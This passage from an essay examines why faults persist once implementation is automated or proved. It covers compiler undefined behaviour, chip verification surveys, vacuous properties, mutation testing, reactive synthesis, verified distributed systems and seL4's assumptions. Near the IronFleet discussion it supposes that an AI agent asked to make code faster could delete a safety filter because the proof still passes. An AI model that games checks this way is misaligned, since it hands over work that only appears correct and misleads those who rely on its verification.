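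They also describe errors in the specification that had not yet caused any harm. For several processors, it omitted some of the registers (the processor's small storage slots) that certain operations overwrite. CompCert happened not to keep lasting values in those registers. If a developer had added a common optimisation that did, the compiler would have produced wrong code while every proof still passed.

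Even two correct proofs may not combine into a single proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the seL4 kernel, who argues that compiling seL4 with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof, because nobody can be certain that both projects' proofs make the same assumptions about C. Heiser prefers to compile the kernel with GCC and then check the binary against the source.

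Engineers who use CompCert can plan around its limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes software for nuclear safety systems. A generator writes the C code, and CompCert compiles it. The developers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

### Undefined behaviour and the deleted safety check

A C program has undefined behaviour when it does something for which the C standard sets no rules, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. The compiler may then produce code that does anything at all. In effect, the programmer promises that the program will never do these things, and the compiler has to translate it correctly only if that promise is kept. The promise is a precondition on the whole program, but the compiler doesn't have to check it, and many programmers don't know everything they have promised.

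Suppose a program keeps a count and wants to add 100 to it. A C integer typically holds values up to 2,147,483,647, so the programmer adds a check for counts that are too large:

```
int add_hundred(int n) {
    if (n + 100 < n)      /* too large? */
        return -1;        /* refuse */
    return n + 100;
}
```

On most processors, a sum that exceeds the maximum wraps around to a negative number. If `n` is 2,147,483,600, then `n + 100` becomes −2,147,483,596, which is less than `n`, so the function rejects the input. The check works when the programmer tests it without optimisation.

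The C standard, however, makes the overflow of a signed integer undefined. An optimising compiler can therefore reason in two steps:

1. If `n + 100` doesn't overflow, it is greater than `n`, so the check is false.
2. If it does overflow, the program has broken its promise and any result is acceptable.

The check has no effect in the first case, and the C standard places no requirements on the compiler in the second, so the compiler deletes the check. The function now returns −2,147,483,596 as though it were a valid count. A proof that the compiler follows the C standard would not have prevented this, because the standard allows the deletion. The programmer has to test for overflow without causing it, for example with `if (n > INT_MAX - 100)`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest value an `int` can hold.

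*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) tested a check of this form on 12 well-known compilers, and 8 deleted it. Two did so even at their lowest optimisation setting. GCC had been doing it since at least 2001. The paper calls code "unstable" if a compiler may change what it does under the C standard but not under an imagined dialect in which numbers wrap around and the other gaps in the standard have the meanings programmers expect. The behaviour of unstable code can therefore depend on the difference between the actual specification and the one programmers assume.

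Their tool, Stack, searched real software for unstable code and found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. When the researchers ran it on the Debian Linux distribution, it reported unstable code in 3,471 (40 percent) of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++ code. These reports are not confirmed bugs, but few were false alarms in the projects where the researchers examined every report. All 11 reports for Kerberos, a login system, led to fixes. Of the 68 reports for the database Postgres, 4 were false alarms about checks that really were redundant, and 26 concerned checks that no compiler in the survey deleted yet.

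Code in the Linux kernel read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null, meaning it pointed to nothing. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so GCC treated the pointer as non-null and removed the check. This turned a mild bug into one that attackers could exploit.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington say that such deletions are neither a compiler bug nor a "spec bug", since the standard permits anything in these cases. This is correct if the only question is whether the compiler and the programmer followed the standard. But a standard that thousands of competent programmers violate without noticing is a poor one, and Wang and colleagues advise language designers to be careful about what they leave undefined. Experts wrote and published the standard, but it was still a failure of validation on a very large scale.

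### From source code to prompts

Compilers, and the logic synthesis tools that turn chip descriptions into circuits, use fixed rules to translate input whose meaning is defined, apart from gaps like those above. A prompt has no defined meaning, and a language model has no fixed rule for translating it. If three models receive the request "remove duplicates", two may interpret it one way and the third another. A majority vote, as in the Csmith method, would show which reading is more common, but the user may have meant the other one. Agents writing a C compiler, as some have done, can compare its output with GCC's, but agents building a new invoicing system from a prompt have no such reference.

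Maintenance differs too. When programmers change one line of source code and recompile, everything else the source code specifies stays the same. When they change one line of a prompt and regenerate the program, anything the prompt didn't specify may also change.

The comparison holds much better for a formal specification. It has a defined meaning, and a checker can test each new implementation against it, so the method of translation no longer needs to be fixed. CompCert already does something like this internally. It uses helper programs to suggest, for instance, which register should hold which variable. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that CompCert does not depend on these "oracles" being right, because it can check their answers. An AI has much the same role when it writes code that a proof checker then verifies.

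Dijkstra thought people should keep using formal notation. Formal texts follow only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He argued that when people call their native tongue natural, they are describing how easily it lets them make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". His example was mathematics. Greek mathematics stalled while it remained verbal, and the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz made modern mathematics possible.

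Dijkstra also disputed that a machine could simply take over some of the user's work. Communicating across an interface takes work, so changing the interface can increase the labor on both sides. He suspected that machines programmed in English or Dutch would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

People have since built machines that can be programmed in natural language, and millions find them easy to use. The title of Haldar's blog post, *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, sums up a common response. Vibe-coding means building software by describing it to an AI. The best argument for that response is that Dijkstra was picturing a literal-minded machine, a "faithful slave" that carries out nonsensical instructions. A current model can read the rest of a project, see that every other list in it keeps one copy of each item, and infer what "remove duplicates"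 means there. If the project doesn't make the meaning clear, the model can ask the user.

This answers much of the complaint about ambiguity, provided the model detects the ambiguity and the answer exists somewhere. It does less to answer the point about interfaces. Each clarifying question gives the user another decision to make, and unless someone records the answers precisely, the next version of the program may depart from them. A careful conversation about an invoicing system therefore ends with a specification, in the form of a list of exact rules.

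In an earlier note on programming languages that imitate familiar notation, Dijkstra considered someone who has to correct a program and understands the problem but not programming. The familiar words will mislead this reader, who will probably be satisfied once they recognise the problem. Someone approving an AI's plain-English summary of a formal specification is in a similar position, because the summary can describe the right problem and still omit the condition that matters.

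## What happened when chip design was automated

Chip makers automated implementation as thoroughly as compiler writers did, and they also routinely prove that the automatic translation is correct. They have more reason to do so, because correcting the logic of a finished chip usually means manufacturing it again, which engineers call a respin. Because respins cost so much, the industry has surveyed its engineers for over twenty years about what goes wrong.

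### From drawn transistors to Verilog

Around 1970, engineers drew a chip's layout by hand, transistor by transistor, and technicians cut the shapes out of large sheets of film. Today engineers write a register-transfer description in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. It specifies the value each register (a small storage cell) will hold after the next tick of the chip's clock, but not which gates compute that value.

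The example below is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared set of wires, called a bus:

```
module arbiter(input clk, input req1, input req2,
               output reg gnt1 = 0, output reg gnt2 = 0);
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    gnt1 <= req1;
    gnt2 <= req2 & ~req1;
  end
endmodule
```

The signal `req1` is on while device 1 is requesting the bus, and `gnt1` is on while it has the bus. At each tick, device 1 gets the bus if it requested it, and device 2 gets the bus if it requested it and device 1 did not.

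Software carries out most of the remaining steps. Logic synthesis turns the description into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Placement gives each gate a position on the chip, and routing lays out the wires. Many netlists compute the same thing, and the tools search for one that is fast and small and uses little power.

Any of these steps could introduce an error, so engineers run an equivalence checker, which proves that the gates match the description. It pairs up the registers in the two versions and compares the logic that feeds each pair. For `gnt2`, the description has "`req2` and not `req1`". Suppose the synthesis tool chose a NOR gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are off, and connected it to `req1` and the inverse of `req2`. The output is on exactly when `req1` is off and `req2` is on, so the two versions match. A person can check the four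 combinations of two inputs, but a hundred inputs have more than 10³⁰, so the checker uses a solver that either finds a combination on which the versions differ or proves that none exists.

This proof has the same limit as CompCert's. In the description, device 2 waits forever if device 1 requests the bus at every tick. The netlist has the same fault, so it is equivalent to the description and the check passes.

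### Where the effort went

Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software formerly called Mentor Graphics, commissions the main survey from Wilson Research Group. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, reports the results. In these surveys, "functional verification" means all the work of checking that a design behaves as intended, so it includes some of what software engineers call validation. Engineers do most of this work by simulation rather than proof.

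The 2016 edition of the survey had 1,738 usable responses. Foster reported in *Trends in Functional Verification* (2016) that verification took 55 percent of the average project's time, up from 46 percent in 2007. Over the same period, the average peak number of verification engineers on a project rose from 4.8 to 11.6, and that of design engineers from 7.8 to 10.5. Design engineers also spent 47 percent of their time on verification.

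The share of project time spent on verification has since levelled off. It was 56 percent in Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, and Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* puts it at roughly half. Debugging is the largest part of a verification engineer's work and seems to be growing, from 39 percent of their time in 2016 to 41 percent in 2020 and 47 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure is from that year's survey, as quoted in *Verification is eating the schedule*, an article by the tool vendor Sigasi.

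These numbers fit Brooks's arithmetic, in which the work that nobody has automated takes up a growing share of the schedule, but they don't prove that automation shifted effort to that work. The earliest survey of this kind dates from 2002, when logic synthesis was already standard, so there are no comparable figures from before automation. Chips also became far more complicated during those years.

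### How often the first chip works

The surveys also track first-silicon success, the share of projects that go into production without a respin. It was about 30 percent for many years. It then fell to 24 percent and, in the 2024 survey, to 14 percent, Foster told Semiconductor Engineering for *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. It was 5 percent in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

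Part of the earlier fall may come from a change in who answered the survey. Until 2022, it recruited from industry lists, including the member list of Siemens' training site. From 2024, it used a company that supplies screened participants. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from the two periods as equivalent. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 still describes recruitment from industry lists.

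The fall from 14 to 5 percent is harder to dismiss, because Siemens EDA says it recruited the same way both times. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs, chips whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. If all 320 answered this question, the 5 percent represents 16 people and has a sampling error of two or three percentage points. But many of them worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. A respin also isn't always a failure. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a rival toolmaker, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins.

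Siemens does not claim to know the cause, but in *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* it favors the explanation that more failures now come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security. A product can fail even if every block is correct and every formal property passes, because nobody stated how the parts should behave together until the first chips ran. That would be a failure of specifications and environment assumptions. The people offering this interpretation know the industry well, but the survey did not measure it.

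### Are specifications the largest cause?

The survey does ask about the causes of functional flaws. Respondents can choose several of five answers:

- design error
- changes in the specification
- an incorrect or incomplete specification
- a flaw in a block reused from inside the company
- a flaw in an external block or in the test environment

Foster wrote in 2016 that design error was the leading cause and that the situation was worsening, and repeated that sentence in an account of the 2022 survey. The trend is less certain than the ranking, because Siemens' report on the 2012 survey found that logic errors had declined over eleven years, while trouble with changing specifications had possibly grown. Foster adds that engineers and managers often complain about specifications.

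In *What ARE the Root Causes of Functional Flaws?*, De Luna (2018) read the same survey differently, adding the two specification answers together. Their total exceeded the figure for design error, and De Luna called the specification "the main culprit". De Luna was marketing director at Agnisys, which sells tools for managing specifications.

The two specification answers can't be added together, because one person can choose both. Suppose that of ten respondents, seven choose design error, five choose a changed specification, and four of those five also choose an incorrect or incomplete specification. The two specification answers add up to nine, more than the seven for design error, but only five people reported any problem with the specification. Schirrmeister made a different mistake when he said that 70 percent of respins were "design errors due to changes in the spec", since the survey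 lists design errors and specification changes as separate causes.

The causes can't be compared properly unless Siemens publishes how many respondents chose at least one specification answer. Even then, the survey counts projects rather than flaws, so a project with fifty design errors and one specification gap would count once under each cause. Respondents also classify mistakes themselves, so an engineer who misread an ambiguous requirement may well report a design error.

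Specification is therefore not the largest single cause that chip engineers report, and these surveys don't show whether the two kinds of specification trouble together exceed the largest one. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which automating implementation leaves only specification errors. But the register-transfer description is both the specification for the gates and people's implementation of what the chip should do, and most "design errors" are mistakes in it. As with FORTRAN, the errors collected in the layer that people still write. Equivalence checking can't remove them, and few chips have a complete formal specification at a higher level to check the description against.

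Changing specifications are a separate problem, because a specification that is right when design begins can be wrong months later. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, a panellist explains that specifications keep changing while a chip is being designed, and that even a simple change means reworking the tests. AI could do much of that work without making anyone better at deciding what the chip should do.

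### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

Chip teams often write formal specifications of single behaviours, called properties, and check them with a model checker, a program that explores every state the design can reach. For device 2, the property "every request is eventually granted" looks like this:

```
G (req2 → F gnt2)
```

G means "at every tick" and F means "now or at some later tick". The arbiter violates the property, and the model checker returns a counterexample in which device 1 requests the bus at every tick.

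Now suppose an engineer set the model checker to keep `req2` off while examining device 1 on its own, then forgot to remove the setting. The property passes vacuously, because device 2 never makes a request that the arbiter could fail to grant. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) uses the same property to illustrate the problem.

A tool can detect this by replacing part of the property and running the check again. If it replaces `gnt2` with "false", the property requires something impossible after every request, so it can hold only if device 2 never sends one. If this version also passes, the grant did not affect the original result. In general, a property passes vacuously if you could replace some part of it with anything without changing the outcome. For a part that occurs only once, trying "true" and "false" is enough, so the test takes at most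 a few extra runs for each part of the formula.

Vacuous passes turned out to be common, even among specialists writing properties for expensive chips. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously, without testing what they were meant to test, in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. The figure summarises their experience and is not a controlled count. The researchers added that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), wrote more cautiously that vacuous passes "often" signal a problem.

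Vacuity detection is now a standard step in commercial model checkers. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies the software that controls AI agents, points out that nothing equivalent exists for the tests and commands that most coding agents must pass before their work counts as finished. *LASA* (2025), a system in which language models write security properties for chips, checks those properties for vacuity.

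### Changing the design to test the properties

Vacuity detection examines the properties that someone has written. To look for missing ones, engineers deliberately damage the design and see whether any property fails. Each small change is a mutation. Suppose the arbiter has two properties: the devices never hold the bus together, and device 1 always gets the bus one tick after asking. Both pass on the original design, and neither does so vacuously. An engineer then changes the line that controls `gnt2`:

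| New line | What the damaged arbiter does | Does a property fail? |
|---|---|---|
| `gnt2 <= req2` | Grants both devices at once | Yes |
| `gnt2 <= 0` | Never grants device 2 | No |
| `gnt2 <= ~req1` | Grants device 2 without a request | No |

Two of the three faults go undetected, and the engineer can use each to identify a property to add. One property is that device 2 gets the bus if it is the only device requesting it, and the other is that device 2 never gets the bus without requesting it.

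A property can depend on a behaviour and still hold when that behaviour is removed. Chockler and colleagues consider a rule that every grant to one user must lead to a later grant to another. If a mutation deletes the first user's only grant, the rule still holds, but vacuously, because no grant is left to trigger it. They therefore check for new vacuous passes as well as new failures, since either shows that the property depended on the part they changed.

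Infineon, a German chip maker, uses mutation checks before it approves a design. Busch's *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking* describes a system there that inserts faults automatically, switches them on one at a time and reruns the proofs. When a fault remains undetected, engineers have to add a property. The method takes a lot of computation, since it needs at least one run per fault and in practice many more. It is also much stricter than measuring which lines a test has run, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

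A specification can get a perfect score and still contain a serious mistake. With the two added properties, the arbiter's specification fixes exactly when device 2 gets the bus, so any change to that behaviour makes a property fail. But device 2 can still wait forever. The properties now require this if device 1 never stops asking for the bus, because device 1 must always get it and the two can never share it. No mutation will reveal the missing fairness rule, since the design has no fairness code to mutate. Busch points out that full coverage of the code does not guarantee the intended behaviour, because the measure doesn't test whether the specification is right. Chockler and colleagues think a behaviour missing from the specification was probably overlooked in the design too, since the designer often writes both.

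### Circuits generated from the specification

In reactive synthesis, a person writes temporal properties instead of a register-transfer description, and a tool either constructs a circuit that satisfies those properties or proves that none exists. The tool treats the problem as a game in which, at each clock tick, the environment chooses the inputs and the circuit chooses the outputs. It searches for a strategy that satisfies the properties whatever the environment does, and that strategy becomes the circuit. If the tool works, every remaining fault lies in the specification or its assumptions, which makes reactive synthesis the purest case of specification quality as the binding constraint.

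A tool given only the two rules that seem to define a fair arbiter (never grant both devices at once, and eventually grant every request) may produce a circuit that alternates the bus between the two devices regardless of requests. This circuit satisfies both rules, but device 2 will often hold the bus while device 1 needs it.

A third rule, that a device gets the bus only if it was requesting it one tick earlier, excludes this circuit, but now no circuit can satisfy all the rules. If both devices request the bus during the same tick and then stop, the arbiter can grant it to only one of them at the next tick, and granting it to the other later would break the third rule. The tool reports that the specification is unrealizable. The author has to add an assumption that devices keep requesting the bus until they get it, or stop requiring the arbiter to grant the bus to a device that has stopped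 requesting it. The tool catches contradictory rules immediately, but when a rule was missing in the first version, it produced a finished circuit without any warning.

Synthesis specifications usually have the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", so a circuit can satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. Suppose the author assumes that each of two devices always replies one tick after a grant and that two replies never arrive together. If an arbiter grants both devices at once, these assumptions can't both hold, and the specification then permits anything the arbiter does.

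Roderick Bloem and colleagues tried reactive synthesis on an industrial design in 2007. They generated an arbiter for AMBA AHB, a widely used bus standard from the chip designer ARM, from properties written in PSL, a standard hardware specification language. In *Specify, Compile, Run*, they reported that the specification was short and much easier to read and change than a Verilog arbiter, but that writing a complete one was not trivial. ARM's document left many aspects of the arbiter undefined, so they had to discuss how a reader might interpret it and what the arbiter should do in each case. Under their fairness rule, the arbiter does not have to grant a request that a device withdraws.

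The generated circuits were also much larger than a hand-written arbiter. Three years after the original specification, Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, wrote a more complete and more compact one for the same arbiter, which reduced both synthesis time and circuit size by about an order of magnitude. The original had left things out even though experts wrote it for a single, well-documented component.

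### AI that writes hardware from prose

Reactive synthesis remained a specialist method, partly because few engineers write temporal logic and partly because the tools struggle with large designs. Language models avoid both obstacles by translating English descriptions into Verilog, but those descriptions lack the exact meaning of temporal logic.

*VClare* (2026) tests how much the quality of that description matters. The researchers took correct, human-written specifications and inserted defects that commonly appear in requirements. Some changes introduced contradictions, for instance by having a reset take effect at once in one section and wait for the clock in another. Others replaced a precise description with an ambiguous phrase. The researchers checked each altered specification by hand to keep it realistic. The models' Verilog became less accurate on both sets of designs, one of which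 consists of larger, multi-module hardware.

The researchers changed only the specification, so the result is good evidence that such defects cause wrong hardware, but it doesn't show how often real specifications contain them. Contradictions are also the easier kind to handle, since a model can detect one and prompt the user to say which section is right.

*SpecLoop* (2026) uses equivalence checking to test written specifications. One language model reads an existing design and writes a specification of it in English. A second model rebuilds the design from that text alone, and a formal tool compares the result with the original. If the rebuilt design compiles but behaves differently, the system treats the specification as incomplete or incorrect and returns the counterexample to the first model, which has to determine whether the text was wrong or merely ambiguous.

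This method can find gaps that a reviewer might overlook, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the text doesn't say which device gets the bus when both request it, the rebuilding model may choose device 1, as many designers would, and the comparison will pass despite the omission. Second, the method assumes the existing design is correct. For the arbiter above, it would aim to produce an accurate English description of a circuit that can make device 2 wait forever. That description could still be useful, because someone who doesn't read Verilog could object to the sentence "device 1 always wins".

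Chip companies have so far used AI mostly to check designs. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of participants in the 2026 survey had used AI for verification beyond trials, though only 9.0 percent called it broadly integrated. The leading uses were debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. These tools can shorten verification, which takes up half of the schedule, but engineers still have to specify the intended behaviour that the tests compare the chip with.

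## Where faults remain in proved and safety-critical systems

In chip surveys, engineers report what went wrong across a whole project. Investigators of accidents and spacecraft errors study individual failures, and they blame the specification much more often.

### Accidents and late errors

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It assigned each incident to the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the counts follow:

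| Phase | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In HSE's *Out of control* (2003), inadequate specification caused three times as many incidents as design and implementation. The analysis covers only 34 incidents, so specification's true share could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent even if HSE had picked them at random, and it probably didn't. HSE uses the case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, which favours incidents with a clear lesson. The analysis is also old, since HSE carried it over unchanged from the 1995 edition.

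*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines software errors in Voyager and Galileo, NASA spacecraft sent to the outer planets. The errors were found late in development, during integration and system testing. Lutz classified 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what in the project had made that mistake likely.

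About half of the safety-related errors (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. Lutz found that the main human mistake behind these faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, although most engineers would call them implementation faults. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of these mistakes. In many of the others, someone presumably misread an existing requirement, which a proof checker would catch if the requirement were formal.

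Faults in the connections between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The programmers made wrong assumptions about the hardware, partly because nobody had documented how it behaved. Errors that did not threaten safety were more often design mistakes.

A spacecraft software review described by NASA (2013) traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated embedded systems keep discovering requirements after deployment.

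The widest collection, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spacecraft, rockets and aircraft. Prokop attributed 22 of them (40 percent) to missing code, including cases where nobody had written a requirement for the situation. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communications when they crossed the international date line. Only 10 incidents (18 percent) were ordinary programming errors, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

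### Hindsight and selection

Prokop classed an incident as missing code if adding code could have averted it, which is easy to conclude after an accident. Anyone can now write the requirement "calculations shall consider crossing the date line", but Prokop doubts that engineers could realistically have written requirements detailed enough to avert many of these errors. A realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the date line error. Prokop also attributed 16 percent of the incidents to things the project could not reasonably have known. If investigators count every surprise as a missing requirement, the share of incidents attributed to requirements will be high however carefully people wrote the specification.

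The classification can also count a faulty assumption as a programming error. Prokop lists the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a programming error because the software converted a number into a format too small to hold it. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path could not produce such a large number, so it is just as reasonable to blame an assumption about the environment that nobody rechecked for the new rocket.

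Selection also raises the share of errors that come from missing requirements, because early tests based on the written requirements remove coding slips but can't reveal what those requirements omit. Lutz's data come from system testing, after those early tests, and accident reports come from later still. This selection is less of a problem than hindsight for predicting which errors will remain after a proof, because proofs also remove coding slips.

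### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Systems with proofs give more direct evidence. A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, so the service keeps running if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when machines fail or messages go missing. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington and Chapar from MIT. Each has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof. The researchers read the code and the specifications, and they compared the systems with one another. They also built a tool that makes the network and the file system misbehave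 in ways the operating system permits, for instance by duplicating a packet or cutting a disk write short. After more than eight months of work they had 16 bugs, which Fonseca and colleagues locate as follows:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Layer joining the proved code to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

Finding no protocol bugs in the proved systems is impressive because the researchers searched specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unproved systems of the same kind and found at least one protocol bug in each. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unproved systems are much larger products with many users. Only 12 of the 555 sampled bugs, about 2 percent, were in the protocols, so a proof of the protocol alone would have left nearly all the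 others in place, most of them in storage and management tools.

The tool bugs could have made any proof worthless. IronFleet's build program read only the verifier's first message and missed a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. It then reported that the program had passed and built it, even when the program asserted something false. The version of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because its package mixed 64-bit and 32-bit files. Another bug caused an interrupted verification run to report that the files had no errors. None of these faults was in the parts of the tools that do the logical reasoning, so the remedy is simple. Running the tool on a plainly wrong program shows whether it rejects it.

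Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code through which a proved program uses the disk and the network. Verdi had eight shim-layer bugs, Chapar three and IronFleet none. Five involved communication, three the disk, and three limits on memory or message size. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang.

### How a duplicated packet breaks the guarantee

Chapar stores values under names, called keys, on several servers. It guarantees causal consistency, which means anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. For example, if one user answers another's question, no reader should be able to find the answer but not the question.

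In the researchers' test, client A stores "NA" under `key` and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under `key-effect`. The servers send each other these updates, and the network happens to deliver one of them twice. A third client, C, uses a server that receives the following:

| Update that arrives | `key` | `key-effect` |
|---|---|---|
| A's first write | NA | (empty) |
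| A's second write | Request | (empty) |
| B's write | Request | Reply |
| A's first write again | NA | Reply |

Client C now reads "Reply" and then "NA", so it sees the effect without the cause.

Chapar has a check meant to prevent this. Each update carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying those. B's reply therefore can't take effect before A's request. But everything that A's first write depends on has already arrived, so the second copy passes the check too, and the server overwrites the newer value with it.

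The algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's shim layer sends updates over UDP, which may lose, duplicate or reorder packets. If a packet is lost, the other server never sees that update and may then refuse every later one that depends on it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R was causal consistency, and the domain knowledge W was false because it included reliable delivery.

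Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model says. Their suggested repairs included no longer using UDP, which would make the model's assumption true, and adding reordering to the model, which would require the proof to cover it.

### Few specification faults or many

The two bugs in the specifications did not make any existing server misbehave. One was in a small test program for Chapar, in which a user uploads a photo and then announces it in a post. The program should have checked that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead, after finding that the post said "Uploaded", it checked that the post was not empty, which can never fail.

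The other concerned IronFleet, whose specification did not say that a server must carry out each request exactly once. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply, and sends the request again. The counter should go up by 1, but the specification also allowed it to go up by 2. Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap formally by combining the library's specification with that of a counter program and proving that a single "add 1" could bring the counter to any value.

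IronFleet's code filtered out repeated requests, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch the filter off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They knew the specification didn't require exactly-once execution, and the consistency property they had set out to prove did not, as they understood it, include it. They added a comment to the code saying so. Applications generally expect exactly-once execution, so the researchers had good reason to count its absence from the specification as a bug.

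Fonseca and colleagues' study could be cited to show that specifications cause few of the faults in proved systems or most of them, depending on what counts as a specification. If a specification is only the statement of what the system must do, 2 of the 16 bugs were specification faults. Their broader definition also includes assumptions about the environment. It adds the 11 shim-layer bugs, because in each case the proved code relied on something that the layer beneath it did not provide. That brings the total to 13 of 16.

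The broad figure includes many bugs that a programmer would call coding mistakes. Verdi erased its old saved copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's text contained any, which let a client insert extra commands. Programmers can fix both bugs without changing the specification of what Verdi must do. A proof that covered the shim layer would have exposed them, if someone had accurately described how disks and networks behave.

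IronFleet suggests that this works. Of the three systems, it had the fewest unproved components and was the only one without shim-layer bugs. Its proofs cover the bytes of each network packet. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, it will prevent many bugs like the 11 found. People could still get the description of the disk and the network wrong, but they can test it and reuse it in other projects.

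The narrow count is also debatable. One Verdi crash happened in code generated from the proved part. When a server has fallen behind, a function collects the requests the server missed. The function returns the right list, but its memory use grows with each entry, and it runs out of memory when the backlog exceeds 500,000 requests. Nobody had specified a memory limit. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as a shim-layer fault, but it is just as fair to call it a missing requirement, which would bring the narrow count to three.

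Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to support precise percentages, but the study is better evidence of how the faults arise. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has another that hides it. The two rarely coincide when people write code with the intended behaviour in mind, which may be why IronFleet's gap did no harm. They are more likely to coincide when a program writes the code by searching for anything the checker accepts, as GenProg did with its sorting tests. An AI agent told to make IronFleet faster could delete the filter for repeated requests, and the proof would still pass.

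### What seL4's proof covers

The seL4 kernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out processor instructions directly. The specification at the top of the proof has about 4,900 lines, so a reviewer who read it instead of the C code would have a little over half as many lines to read, but in a notation that few programmers know.

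By showing that the C code meets this specification, the proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. The original proof relied on the compiler, but the researchers later extended it to the binary code that the processor runs. The project openly lists what it still assumes, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes these assumptions as the place where faults can still occur:

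- The assembly code is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that access memory directly do not interfere with the kernel.

The separation between programs can depend on a single assumption about cache management. A processor keeps a small table of recently used memory addresses so that it doesn't have to look up every access. Suppose the kernel takes a block of memory from program A and gives it to program B. It must also clear A's old entry from the table, or A may go on reading memory that now belongs to B. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that the assembly code does this correctly. A missing "clear" instruction would therefore break the separation between the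 two programs, even though the proof about the C code would still be valid.

A mistake in seL4's unproved assembly, hardware-management or start-up code would be an ordinary coding error, much like the shim-layer bugs. The developers review this code by hand and left it unproved because of limited time and money. They say the proof's assumptions about it could all be eliminated in theory. Two other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and seL4's own team proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. If proofs took less time and money, fewer of these assumptions should remain, but the hardware would still have to match its model. The developers also warn that users may expect behaviour from the kernel that none of the proved properties capture.

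### KRACK and the proofs about WPA2

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK) on WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used at the time. Researchers at Stanford had proved properties of WPA2's connection procedure twelve years earlier, and the attack didn't contradict their proof.

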